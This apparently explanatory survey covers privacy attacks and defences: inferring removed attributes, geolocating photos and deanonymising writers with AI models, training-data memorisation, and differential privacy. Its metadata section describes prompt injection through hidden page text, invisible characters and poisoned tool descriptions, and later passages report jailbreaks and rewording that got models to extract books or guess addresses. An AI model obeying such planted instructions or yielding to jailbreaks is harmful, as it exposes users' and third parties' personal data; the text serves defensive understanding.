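The average age is 45, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Years in work average 20 with a standard deviation of 10, and years with the bank average 12 with a standard deviation of 8. Both have a correlation of 0.8 with age and 0.6 with each other. An attacker can take all these numbers from published statistics about similar people.

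One customer has worked for 35 years, which is 1.5 standard deviations above average, and has been with the bank for 16 years, which is 0.5 above. Because the two attributes overlap, each gets a weight of 0.8 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.5. The attacker's estimate is

45 + 15 × (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 60.

The unexplained share of the variation in age is 1 − 2 × 0.8² / (1 + 0.6) = 0.2, so the typical error is 15 × √0.2, or about 6.7 years.

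| What the attacker uses | Estimated age | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Average age only | 45 | 15 years |
| Years with the bank | 51 | 9 years |
| Years in work | 63 | 9 years |
| Both | 60 | 6.7 years |

Deleting the age column removed the exact ages, but an attacker could still recover 80% of the variation in age. If the bank also deleted the years-in-work column, the attacker's typical error would rise only to 9 years.

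Statisticians fill gaps in medical surveys in the same way, which they call imputation. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data*, conclude that "every better imputer is a better attack". They ran 14 attacks on tables that 13 methods had altered or replaced with artificial records. The attacker knew a few attributes of each target, such as age and sex, and had to infer the rest. Which attributes the attacker knew mattered more than how many. Two traditional methods, suppressing cells and swapping values between records, left tables the most exposed because both publish parts of real records.

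Golob and colleagues also ran the attacks on people from the same population whose records were not in the data. Most of the attackers' success carried over to these people, so it came mainly from general patterns rather than stored records. Dropping a typical person's record would therefore do little to prevent others from guessing that person's attributes. Removal can help people with unusual combinations of attributes more. Among the artificial tables, those generated by a diffusion model put such people at particular risk.

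### Overlearning

Encoding seems like a way to avoid this problem. A phone could convert a record into a list of numbers, called a representation, and send only that to a company's server, which would use it to make a prediction. Ideally, the representation would contain exactly the information needed for the prediction.

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found that the representations of a model trained to predict one label usually also contain information about attributes outside its task. They call this "overlearning". To test for it, they trained models on ordinary tasks and gave an attacker the representations. The attacker also had separate examples with known sensitive attributes, ran them through the same encoder, and trained a second model to infer the attribute from the representation.

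One dataset held the medical records of more than 55,000 patients, with age removed. A model used 112 yes-or-no features from these records to predict whether a patient's score on an index of mortality risk was above zero. An attacker then used the model's representations to guess which of nine age bands each patient was in, and was right 32.5% of the time, compared with 16% for always guessing the most common band. A representation cannot contain more information about a patient's age than the record it came from, so the other features must already have revealed something about age. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) makes the general point that an attribute can leak from a representation even if it was never an input. It recommends measuring how much the representation adds to what an attacker could already guess from population frequencies or ordinary imputation.

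Other models learned attributes with little connection to their task. A model trained to tell men from women in photographs produced representations from which the attacker inferred race 62% of the time, against 43% for guessing. The result was almost the same when all the training faces were of one race, so leaving out the other races did not stop the model from learning features that distinguish them. Song and Shmatikov suggest that complex data leads models to learn general features that serve many purposes.

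An overlearned model can also be a better starting point for a different task than an untrained one. Song and Shmatikov retrained their models to predict the sensitive attributes, using 2% to 10% as much data as the original training. Retraining beat training from scratch by 7 to 15 percentage points for identifying people from their faces, but had no consistent advantage for inferring age from health records.

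### Censoring representations

Developers can try to train the unwanted attribute out of a representation. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) did this by training two models against each other. An adversary is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the representation, and an encoder is trained to produce representations that make this prediction fail but still support the main task. A later approach, information-theoretic censoring, penalises the encoder directly for keeping information about the attribute and about the input in general.

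Song and Shmatikov tested both. The table shows how often the attacker inferred the sensitive attribute correctly.

| Main task | Attribute inferred | Guessing | No censoring | Adversarial censoring | Information-theoretic censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality risk from health records | Age band | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 26.6% |
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
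| Indoor or outdoor scene | Exact type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% |
| Author's age from a tweet | Author's identity | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | Not tested |

Adversarial censoring barely affected the inference of age from health records, although it lowered accuracy on the main task from 84.3% to 80.2%. On tweets, it lowered main-task accuracy by 18 percentage points, and most of the leak remained. An attacker could undo some of the censoring by training another model to convert censored representations back into more revealing ones. For race, this raised the attacker's accuracy from 53.3% to 59.4%.

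Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring cannot prevent overlearning without ruining the model. In their results for scenes, however, information-theoretic censoring reduced the attacker's accuracy almost to chance, while accuracy on the main task fell only from 91.4% to 89.8%. This suggests that censoring can work for some combinations of task and attribute if the developer knows which attribute to hide and has examples of it.

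Hiding everything except the task is much harder. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) prove that a useful representation must leak something besides the label whenever no input completely rules out any label. Suppose that guessing the most common label is right 50% of the time and the representation raises this to 90%, a factor of 1.8. The representation then also improves an attacker's accuracy on some other attribute by a factor of about 1.8 or more, even if the attacker already knows the label. The proof covers every possible encoder, but it does not show that the leaked attribute is sensitive. It also does not apply when the input fully determines the label, because the encoder could then send only the label.

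In experiments on photographs of faces, Stadler and colleagues found such an attribute for every task they tried. When they censored the attribute that leaked most, it leaked less but another attribute leaked more. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. They also found the trade-off in two tabular datasets.

The label can be revealing too. In the face data, whether someone had labelled a person "attractive" correlated with the person's perceived gender, so a service that received only that label, without a photograph or representation, could guess gender more accurately than before receiving it.

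## Stripping metadata and identifiers from text and images

Photo and document files usually contain metadata, which are labelled fields that describe the picture or text. A phone, for example, can record the coordinates where the user took each photo. Stripping deletes these fields and leaves the content unchanged.

| Metadata | Example | What stripping leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Camera location tag | Coordinates of the user's home | The house and street in the picture |
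| Author name | Name in a document's properties | A signature in the text, and the writing style |
| Timestamp | Time of a photo | Shadows, or a clock on the wall |
| Revision history | A sentence the writer deleted before sending | The same fact elsewhere in the document |
| Image description | Text that a screen reader speaks in place of a picture | The picture |
| Tool description | Text explaining to an agent what a tool does | The tool's name, inputs and results |

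### What stripping removes

Stripping metadata takes little effort because a file format's specification defines where each field is. A program can copy a photo's pixels into a new file, along with the few fields it needs, such as orientation, and then list the new file's fields to check that the location tag is gone. Nobody has to judge what the picture shows. Researchers routinely strip metadata. For example, *Where on Earth?* (2025), a test of how well models locate images, uses only images without camera metadata.

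As with the hospital's records, who can see the data depends on when it is removed. A social network that removes location tags after upload hides the coordinates from other users but has already received them itself.

Free text has no specification that identifies which parts are private. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that nobody could write one, because whether a passage is private depends on context. A program can recognise a phone number by its format, but no format identifies a phrase like "the week after the funeral" as private. Tools that delete identifiers from text therefore concentrate on names, addresses, numbers and similar items.

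### Locating a photo without its tag

A photo can show where it was taken even after its location tag is deleted. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 iPhone photos in six parts of California, including selfies and pictures of private homes. They gave the photos, without location tags, to 13 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and had them guess where each photo was taken. For comparison, 268 people with little experience of the task also made guesses. California law treats a location as precise if it places someone within 1,850 feet (564 metres). The table shows how often a single guess was that close.

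| Guesser | Within 564 metres | Median error | Gave a usable address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 6.0% | 37.2 km | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 17.4% | 4.4 km | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.7% | 4.6 km | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5.3% | 30.0 km | 24% |

The median errors cover only photos for which the guesser gave an address, so a model that skips hard photos gets a lower median error. Claude Opus 4 did poorly mainly because it seldom answered, but this gave little protection. When the researchers reworded the request, it gave an address for 94% of the photos it had left unanswered, although few of those addresses were within 564 metres of the true location.

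How accurately models can locate an image without metadata depends heavily on the type of picture. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models on such images. GPT-4.1 placed 61% of images resembling social media posts within 1 km of their true location. Of 500 street views from around the world, it placed only 11.6% within 100 km. About 85% of the images resembling social media posts contained text, so shop names and street signs probably explain much of the difference.

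Newer models come close to expert players at working out where a street scene is. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the world championship finals of GeoGuessr, a game in which players locate Street View scenes. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, equivalent to an error of about 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, or about 70 km. When the model could not move along the street, its score rose to 4,646, or about 110 km, so it could find enough clues from one spot. The comparison with the finalists is loose, because they had one minute and a map, while the model had up to 40 steps and no map. Ordinary players do much worse. In *GeoAgent* (2026), six volunteers, ranging from beginners to intermediate players, averaged errors of 1,720 to 3,751 km.

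A defender could try to remove the clues from the picture as well. Luo and colleagues found that models relied on architecture, plants, lighting, number plates, street signs and rubbish bins. Blurring these clues gave limited protection because the models used others. Mao and colleagues cut off the top or bottom half of every view. Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score, although it could tilt the camera to see some of what was missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only 33%, so a blurred or cropped photo that defeats one model may not defeat another.

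### Inferring attributes from writing

Text without names can still contain clues about its writer. Someone who complains about a first mortgage and a toddler's sleep reveals a likely age range and family situation. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) measured how well a language model could infer attributes such as age, income, occupation and place of birth from 723 labelled comments by fictional people. GLM-5, a large model from Zhipu AI, inferred 62.0% of the attributes correctly, and still inferred 61.0% after Microsoft's Azure tool had deleted the identifiers it recognised.

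Inferences about real people can be accurate too. In *Social-HUMINT* (2026), 14 participants each rated 18 inferences that a system had drawn from their social media. Only 13 of the 252 ratings were below 4 out of 5, and two participants gave 11 of those. The group was small, and people may rate a vague guess about themselves generously.

### Linking accounts to people

An attacker can combine inferred attributes to find out who wrote something. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, usernames and personal links from the summary. An agent with web search then correctly named 226 users (67%). It named the wrong person for 25 and usually gave no name for the rest. Each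 attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers say the same work could take a human investigator hours, but they did not measure this.

A second experiment started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. It had four steps:

1. A model summarised what each person had revealed about themselves.
2. Software converted the summaries into lists of numbers and found the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile.
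3. One model chose the likeliest account, and a stronger model checked the match.
4. The stronger model gave a confidence score, and the researchers discarded matches below a threshold.

With the threshold set so that 99% of the remaining matches were correct, the method found 45.1% of the people. An older method, which compared structured attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages, found 0.1%.

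These rates may overstate the risk to people trying to stay anonymous, since everyone in both experiments had publicly linked their accounts. The researchers also tested the agent on transcripts of scientists discussing their use of AI, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The agent appeared to correctly name 9 of the 33 scientists they tried to identify, although nobody could fully verify the matches.

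People who write more are easier to identify. In a test on Reddit film discussions, researchers split each user's posts into two profiles and tried to match them. Allowing one match in ten to be wrong, they matched 3.1% of users whose profiles shared one film and 48.1% of those whose profiles shared ten or more. Deleting a single revealing post may therefore do little to protect someone with a long posting history.

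Writing style can reveal who wrote a text even after identifying facts have been removed. *I Am No One* (2026) describes a writer's style by sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. Some scientific journals remove authors' names from papers before review, but *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) warns that a reviewer with a few possible authors in mind could ask a model which of them wrote the paper. According to *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), the features that make a paraphrase sound like its author also make the author identifiable, so an assistant that drafts messages in the user's own voice cannot easily hide who the user is.

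### Rewriting text to remove clues

A defender can have a language model rewrite the text instead of deleting names. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024) presents an adversarial method in which a model first guesses the writer's attributes from the text, as an attacker would. A second step edits the text to remove whatever made those guesses possible, and the two steps repeat.

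Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh compared this method, using Claude Haiku 4.5, with GRASP, a small model they trained to hide attributes while preserving meaning. GRASP can run on the user's device, so the private text need not go to another company. The table shows results for the 723 comments. They used GLM-5 both as the attacker and to judge meaning and readability.

| Version of the comments | Attributes inferred | Meaning kept (out of 100) | Readability (out of 100) |
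|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Identifiers deleted by Azure | 61.0% | 93.6 | 92.2 |
| Rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 75.5 | 99.1 |
| Rewritten by GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 60.9 | 99.3 |
| Rewritten by GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 42.1 | 98.2 |

Rewriting gave much more privacy than deletion, but the most private version lost more than half of the meaning. A user could easily miss this loss because the text still read well, whereas a black bar shows that something is missing. The judge also marked the most private versions down for invented content.

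Some attributes were much easier to hide than others. Claude's rewriting reduced correct inferences of location from 47% to 9%, but of income only from 56% to 49%. A few words often reveal a location, while signs of income can appear in everything a person writes about. On a harder set of 500 texts that revealed attributes through context, GLM-5 inferred 78.1% of the attributes from the originals, 45.4% after Claude's rewriting and 33.2% from GRASP's most private versions.

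In the 2024 study, by contrast, adversarial rewriting preserved meaning better than Azure's deletions, scoring 0.73 out of 1 against 0.47. The most likely explanation is that Azure deleted more in those tests. Deletion preserves meaning when there is little to delete, but then it also adds little privacy.

When training one variant of the rewriter GRASP, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalised it only if the attacker guessed correctly. It learned to reword clues just enough to mislead that attacker, but a stronger one could still read them. They therefore penalised the final version whenever the attacker guessed confidently, right or wrong, which pushed it to remove the clues.

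Rewriting also requires someone to decide what to hide. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) generated medical conversations, chatbot sessions and meeting transcripts about fictional people, using realistic combinations of attributes from US census data. It counted a person as re-identified if the attacker recovered either a direct identifier, such as a name or phone number, or a set of attributes, such as birth date and occupation, that would fit fewer than five people in the country. The table shows the share of people re-identified.

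| Method | Stated plainly | Stated in an unusual form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Average of 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Adversarial rewriting, complete list of attributes | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Adversarial rewriting, a third of the list | 44% | 64% | 22% |

The risk in the last column is low even without a tool because those texts only hinted at attributes and contained no direct identifiers. The average tool barely reduced that risk. Azure did better than most, but often deleted words that were not sensitive.

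Adversarial rewriting worked very well when the rewriter had a complete list of what to hide. When two-thirds of the list was missing, it did no better than an average tool on plainly stated details. Adding ten irrelevant attributes to the complete list did little harm, so a developer who is unsure what could identify someone is better off making the list too long than too short. However, a longer list may lead the rewriter to remove details the message needs. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) addresses this by removing only clues that do not serve the writer's purpose. For example, if a patient asks about a drug for children, the rewriter would keep the child's age but remove the hint about where the family lives.

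### Metadata as a way in

Metadata can also carry an attack. An agent may read a web page's underlying file, which can include content the browser does not display, such as image descriptions, programmers' comments, and hidden text. An attacker who puts an instruction in one of these places can reach the agent without alerting a person who checks the page.

Some characters are invisible by design, such as those that control how neighbouring letters join. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of the 235 control and formatting characters tested had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a data file. An attacker can encode a message in a sequence of such characters.

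Models do not readily obey invisible instructions hidden in text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) gave five models trivia questions containing an invisible instruction to give a different answer, and collected 8,308 replies. Without tools or hints, the models followed the instruction at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code, the rate was between 0% and 11%. It reached 100% in some cases when models with the tool were also told in their instructions that the text contained a hidden message. An attacker who controls only a web page cannot normally add that explanation to the model's instructions, but one who also controls a tool's description might. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, so the rates may not apply to current models.

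Tool descriptions are a more direct route because the agent is supposed to act on them. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which each tool supplies a description of what it does. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems, notes that descriptions can contain text that the model reads but the interface does not show to a human reviewer. *MCPTox* (2025) calls this tool poisoning. Unlike an injection in a tool's results, a poisoned description can influence the agent before it runs any tool. *MCPXKIT* (2025) reports success rates above 70% for two such attacks in small tests of ten runs each. One changed how the agent used other, harmless tools, and the other made it prefer the attacker's tool.

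### What stripping stops

A defender can normalise content, or convert it to a standard form, before the agent reads it. For a web page, this could mean keeping only the text that a browser would display, so that instructions in code comments or hidden text never reach the agent. Unlike a filter that looks for suspicious language, this method does not have to recognise an attack.

Normalising has to allow for legitimate uses of the same fields. Graves warns that deleting every invisible character would break some Indian scripts and emoji, and recommends targeting the patterns that encode messages. The filter also has to identify characters by their codes, since a character may be invisible in one program and visible in another. Removing image descriptions would hurt blind users and any agent that reads pages through the accessibility tree.

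A developer cannot strip out tool descriptions, because an agent uses them to choose its tools. Instead, the developer can write the descriptions, or approve the full text of each one and block later changes. This keeps outsiders from adding new instructions, but only if the reviewer sees everything the model will read and notices any problems.

None of these measures stops an instruction in the visible text of a page. In Liu's booking tests, for example, the request that extracted personal details was in a customer review. The assistant could ignore all reviews, but then it could not tell the user that other diners with allergies had complained about the kitchen. An attacker can also make visible text look like trusted metadata, and a program that deletes metadata fields would miss it. Revealing a hidden instruction helps only if someone reads the page, and people use agents partly to avoid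 doing that.

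## Removing personal data from training text

Rewriting a message protects only what someone is about to send. Developers have already collected huge amounts of text from the web, including forum posts, contact pages and leaked emails, and a model trained on this text may repeat parts of it to strangers. Developers can try to remove the personal data before training, but there is too much text to check by hand.

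### How a model memorises text

Training adjusts a language model's weights to make the correct next token in a passage slightly more likely. Most text follows patterns that recur elsewhere, so the model can learn to predict it without storing any particular passage. But a phone number follows almost no pattern, so the model can predict its digits reliably only by memorising them.

Work from 2022 found that memorisation increases with how often a text appears in the training data, the size of the model and the length of the matching text in the prompt. Each repetition adjusts the weights in the same direction, and a larger model has more room to store details. A prompt that matches the original text recreates the context in which the model learned what comes next.

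*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) measured how model size affects the leakage of real personal data, using the Pythia models, whose training data is public. Maricato chose 500 training documents that contained an email address or phone number, gave each model the text just before it, and collected 32 continuations. A document counted as leaked if the model produced the exact address or number after that text but not after unrelated text. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, leaked 5.6% of the documents, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, leaked 16.6%. The largest model leaked 21.3% of the email addresses and 9.5% of the phone numbers.

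### Telling memorisation from coincidence

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which is a property of the model's weights, from extraction, in which the model reproduces the text. A model may have memorised a passage that it never produces in any test. The usual extraction test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training text and checks whether it produces the other 50. Fifty tokens is about 37 words, so a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

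Shorter matches can overstate memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (*Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, another model with public training data, on passages from Wikipedia. It produced the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.5% of passages from its training data, but also for about 1.8% of similar passages that were not in that data. So about a quarter of the apparent memorisation came from the text being predictable.

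To correct for this, they score each passage by the probability that the model generates all of it. For a passage *y* of ℓ tokens after a prompt *p*, the score is

*q*(*y* | *p*) = *q*(*y*₁ | *p*) × *q*(*y*₂ | *p*, *y*₁) × … × *q*(*y*_ℓ | *p*, *y*₁, …, *y*_ℓ₋₁).

They then score *N* similar passages from outside the training data and count how many, *k*, score at least as high as the passage under test. They call the passage memorised only if (*k* + 1) / (*N* + 1) is no higher than a limit set in advance, such as 1%. If the comparison passages are a fair match, the test will wrongly flag text from outside the training data at a rate no higher than that limit.

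For some books, a probability of only about 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage, or about 29% per token on average, was enough to distinguish it from comparable text that Llama 3.1 70B had not seen. Extracting such a passage by prompting alone would take about 10²⁷ attempts, which is infeasible. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a memorised passage extractable only if the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. A low probability can still matter for privacy, since an attacker who can read the model's probabilities might use them to choose the right phone number from a short list.

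A recent dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* centres on the choice of test. The paper reports that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Cooper objects that this figure counts any match of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt, and that the prompts contained detailed summaries of the text. But Cooper accepts the paper's matches of hundreds of words as real extraction, and agrees that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier, even if the new training data does not contain it.

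### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. Membership alone can reveal private information. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses blood tests to predict how well a cancer treatment will work. Learning that someone's record was used to train it reveals that they have cancer.

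Knolle and colleagues trained 200 versions of each of several medical models on different random groups of patients. They scored the attack on each patient by the probability that a model trained on the patient's record is more confident about it than a model that was not. Scores range from 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing, to 1. Averaged over all patients, the attack often did little better than guessing, but it was almost perfect for a few. With one large model for diagnosing skin conditions, the attack scored at least 0.95 on about one patient in ten.

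Averages can also make an attack look better than it is. On a popular benchmark for language models, Maricato found that a simple classifier could tell training texts from others with a score of 0.97 by looking only at their words, without using the model, because the training texts described older events. On a fairer benchmark, sampling the model's output did not significantly improve on such a classifier. An audit that relied on this average would have missed the documents whose email addresses and phone numbers Maricato extracted.

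### What current models give away

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. These are averages for particular models, datasets and tests, so they are a poor guide to whether a model has memorised any one person's data.

The evidence on personal data is mixed, and most of it comes from older open models. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers gave GPT-J-6B, a model from 2021, a blank email header 5,000 times. Its replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from the public archive of emails from the energy company Enron in its training data.

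*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that such leaks are rarer than they seem. The researchers tested three multilingual models in 32 languages, prompting them with the text that came before each email address or phone number in the training data. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. Nearly all the successes came when the prompt already revealed most of the answer, for example through the person's name or a fax number that differed by a digit or two. Without such clues, the success rate was close to zero.

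This casts some doubt on Maricato's 16.6% figure. The check with unrelated text rules out addresses that the model produces regardless of context, but not those it could guess from a name and company just before the address. Running the same test on documents outside the training data would show how many of the leaks were guesses. Removing a record would not prevent such guesses, nor does it stop a model from inferring facts about people who are absent from its training data.

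The clearest evidence on commercial models concerns books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in August and September 2025. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter book each model reproduced almost word for word in its most successful run.

| Model | Share of the book | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
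| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Most of the experiments on other books extracted 10% or less of the text. A famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, whereas a private person's phone number may appear once, so these results do not measure how much personal data can be extracted. All four developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that each generation of Google's open Gemma models has memorised less than the one before.

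### Removing duplicates

Repetition increases memorisation, so developers usually start by removing repeated text. According to *Merlin* (2026), Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that deleting exact repeats cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold.

Deduplication may do much less to protect email addresses and phone numbers. Maricato compared two Pythia models of the same size, one trained on deduplicated data. The standard model leaked 12.8% of the documents and the deduplicated one 14.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. Both models trained on the same total amount of text, so the deduplicated model went through its smaller dataset about one and a half times, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit. The test was also too small to detect a reduction of a few percentage points.

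Deduplication also tends to miss near-copies, such as a contact page that a company reissues every year with a new date. To measure how much these matter, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, added artificial 100-token passages and altered copies of them to the training data of four models. They then calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced was equivalent to at least 0.6 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced was equivalent to between 0.13 and 0.19.

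Near-copies are very common. SlimPajama is a large training dataset with duplicate documents already removed, yet a passage with 1,000 exact copies in it has on average another 3,000 that differ in about a tenth of their tokens. If each near-copy counts for 0.6 of an exact copy, these 3,000 contribute as much to memorisation as 1,800 exact copies would. Deleting every exact repeat would then leave most of the cause of memorisation in place. A developer could delete near-copies too, but a definition loose enough to catch them would also remove legitimate text that shares a format, such as contracts and recipes.

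### Masking identifiers

Masking leaves a document in the dataset but replaces names, addresses and numbers with placeholders. Krčo and colleagues tested anonymisation tools and found that they miss many details that are written unusually or only implied. A model can also memorise remaining details that act as proxies for the masked ones.

There is less direct evidence on how masking affects what a model memorises. A 2023 study by Lukas and colleagues found that personal data still leaked after masking, according to Luo, Chen and colleagues. Maricato cites the same study as finding that masking also made models less useful. Some models, particularly in healthcare, need personal details for their intended use, so a developer cannot always mask everything the software finds.

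Google filters some personal information out of the training data for its Gemma models, but *VaultGemma* reports detectable memorisation in every Gemma model that Google trained in the ordinary way. The test covered all kinds of text, so it does not show how much personal data got past the filter.

### Excluding whole sources

A developer can avoid having to recognise identifiers by leaving out an entire source. Had the training data excluded the Enron archive, GPT-J-6B could have memorised those 374 addresses only from copies elsewhere.

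Researchers have not directly measured how much this reduces leaks of personal data, but Maricato's results allow a rough estimate. The largest Pythia model leaked data from about 34 of the 95 documents containing code, markup or configuration files, which is about three times the rate for ordinary prose (49 of 405 documents). Leaving out all the code would therefore have prevented about 41% of the leaks, assuming that nothing else changed, but it would also have produced a model that was bad at programming.

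Excluding a source works best when it contains a lot of personal data and little else of value, as a directory of home addresses does. Developers can also exclude material to prevent a model from learning about a whole subject, but then they have to identify a topic rather than a person's details.

### Blocking verbatim output

A developer can also try to stop memorised text from reaching the user without changing the weights. One way is to compare each reply with a list of protected text and block any match. Maricato considers this more promising than changing how randomly the model chooses its words, which had little effect on extraction. However, it works only for data the developer knows about, and the list itself must be protected. Exact matching also misses a phone number that the model writes out in words.

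Developers also train models to refuse requests for protected text. Tests by Ahmed and colleagues showed that these safeguards were unreliable in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the book when asked, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many attempts to jailbreak as Claude, and it refused to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers checked again in December 2025, the extraction method still worked on some of the systems.

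None of this helps once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run it without the block.

### How one person's data affects another's

All these defences treat memorisation as a problem with particular pieces of text. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found that whether a model leaks one person's data also depends on what it learns about other people.

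In their main experiments, the researchers inserted email addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia articles, with each address appearing exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They saved a copy of the model after every tenth of training, prompted each copy with 25,000 snippets of web text, and searched its replies for the addresses. They also ran experiments with Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B and a collection of legal documents.

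Some addresses did not appear in the model's replies right after it had trained on them, but appeared later, after it had trained on other text. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorisation they found. The later text usually shared fragments with the address, such as a first name. To test whether these fragments were the cause, the researchers deleted later text that matched the names in 177 such addresses and repeated that part of the training. All but 10 of the addresses stopped appearing. A developer who checks a model for leaks and then fine-tunes it on new customer data may therefore expose people whose data did not leak during the check.

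Adding people to a dataset can also expose those already in it. Borkar and colleagues made ten versions of the dataset, containing from 10% to 100% of the addresses, and fine-tuned a new model on each. The model trained on half the addresses revealed 57 of them, while the model trained on all of them revealed 283. Part of this increase came from addresses in both datasets. When the model chose each word at random from the 40 most likely options, as chatbots often do in some form, the addresses in the smallest dataset leaked up to about 7.5 times as often if the model had also trained on all the others. More data led to more leaks in 41 of 45 comparisons.

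Removing people's data had a similar side effect, exposing addresses that had not leaked before. The researchers deleted every address the model had revealed, fine-tuned the original model again on what was left, and repeated the same prompts. It took four rounds of deletion before no new addresses appeared, and different prompts might have found others. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Because retraining always involves some chance, the researchers trained five more models on the full dataset for comparison, and these revealed fewer addresses than the models trained after deletions. The newly exposed addresses had been close to leaking from the start, since they were already more predictable to the original model than those that never appeared.

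Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, had earlier found the same pattern in image classifiers. They ran a membership inference attack on models trained on subsets of 50,000 small pictures, deleted the 5,000 most exposed pictures and trained new models on the rest. With a threshold that allowed one false alarm in 10,000, the attack had originally identified 1.5% of all the training pictures, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that remained after the deletion. The researchers therefore expected the attack to identify 0.1% when run on the new models, but it identified 0.6%. The most exposed pictures were unusual ones, and deleting them made other pictures unusual compared with the rest.

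These experiments used fairly small models, and Borkar and colleagues studied only email addresses, so the size of the effects in a leading commercial model is unknown. But the results suggest that finding the people at risk and deleting their data once is not enough. If a company removes one person's data at their request, someone else may become more exposed, and the company would have to test the new model to find out.

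### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let *M* be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ.

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much the record can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0, the record makes no difference, and the model can learn nothing from it. If ε is 2, including the record can make a result at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The parameter δ (delta) is an allowance for cases where that limit does not hold, and developers set it close to zero.

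Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's record was in the training data. If the model was trained with differential privacy at ε = 2, and ignoring δ, nothing the attacker learns from the model can justify raising that estimate above 88%. At ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%, so a model can meet the definition of differential privacy with a very weak guarantee.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how training works. For each record, the software calculates how the model's weights should change, and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then sums the changes from a large batch of records and adds random noise, which helps to hide any one record's contribution.

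Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the model, including an address in a format that no filter would catch. The limit holds whatever else is in the dataset. Filtering sets no such limit, so any data the filter misses can affect the model as much as it would have without filtering.

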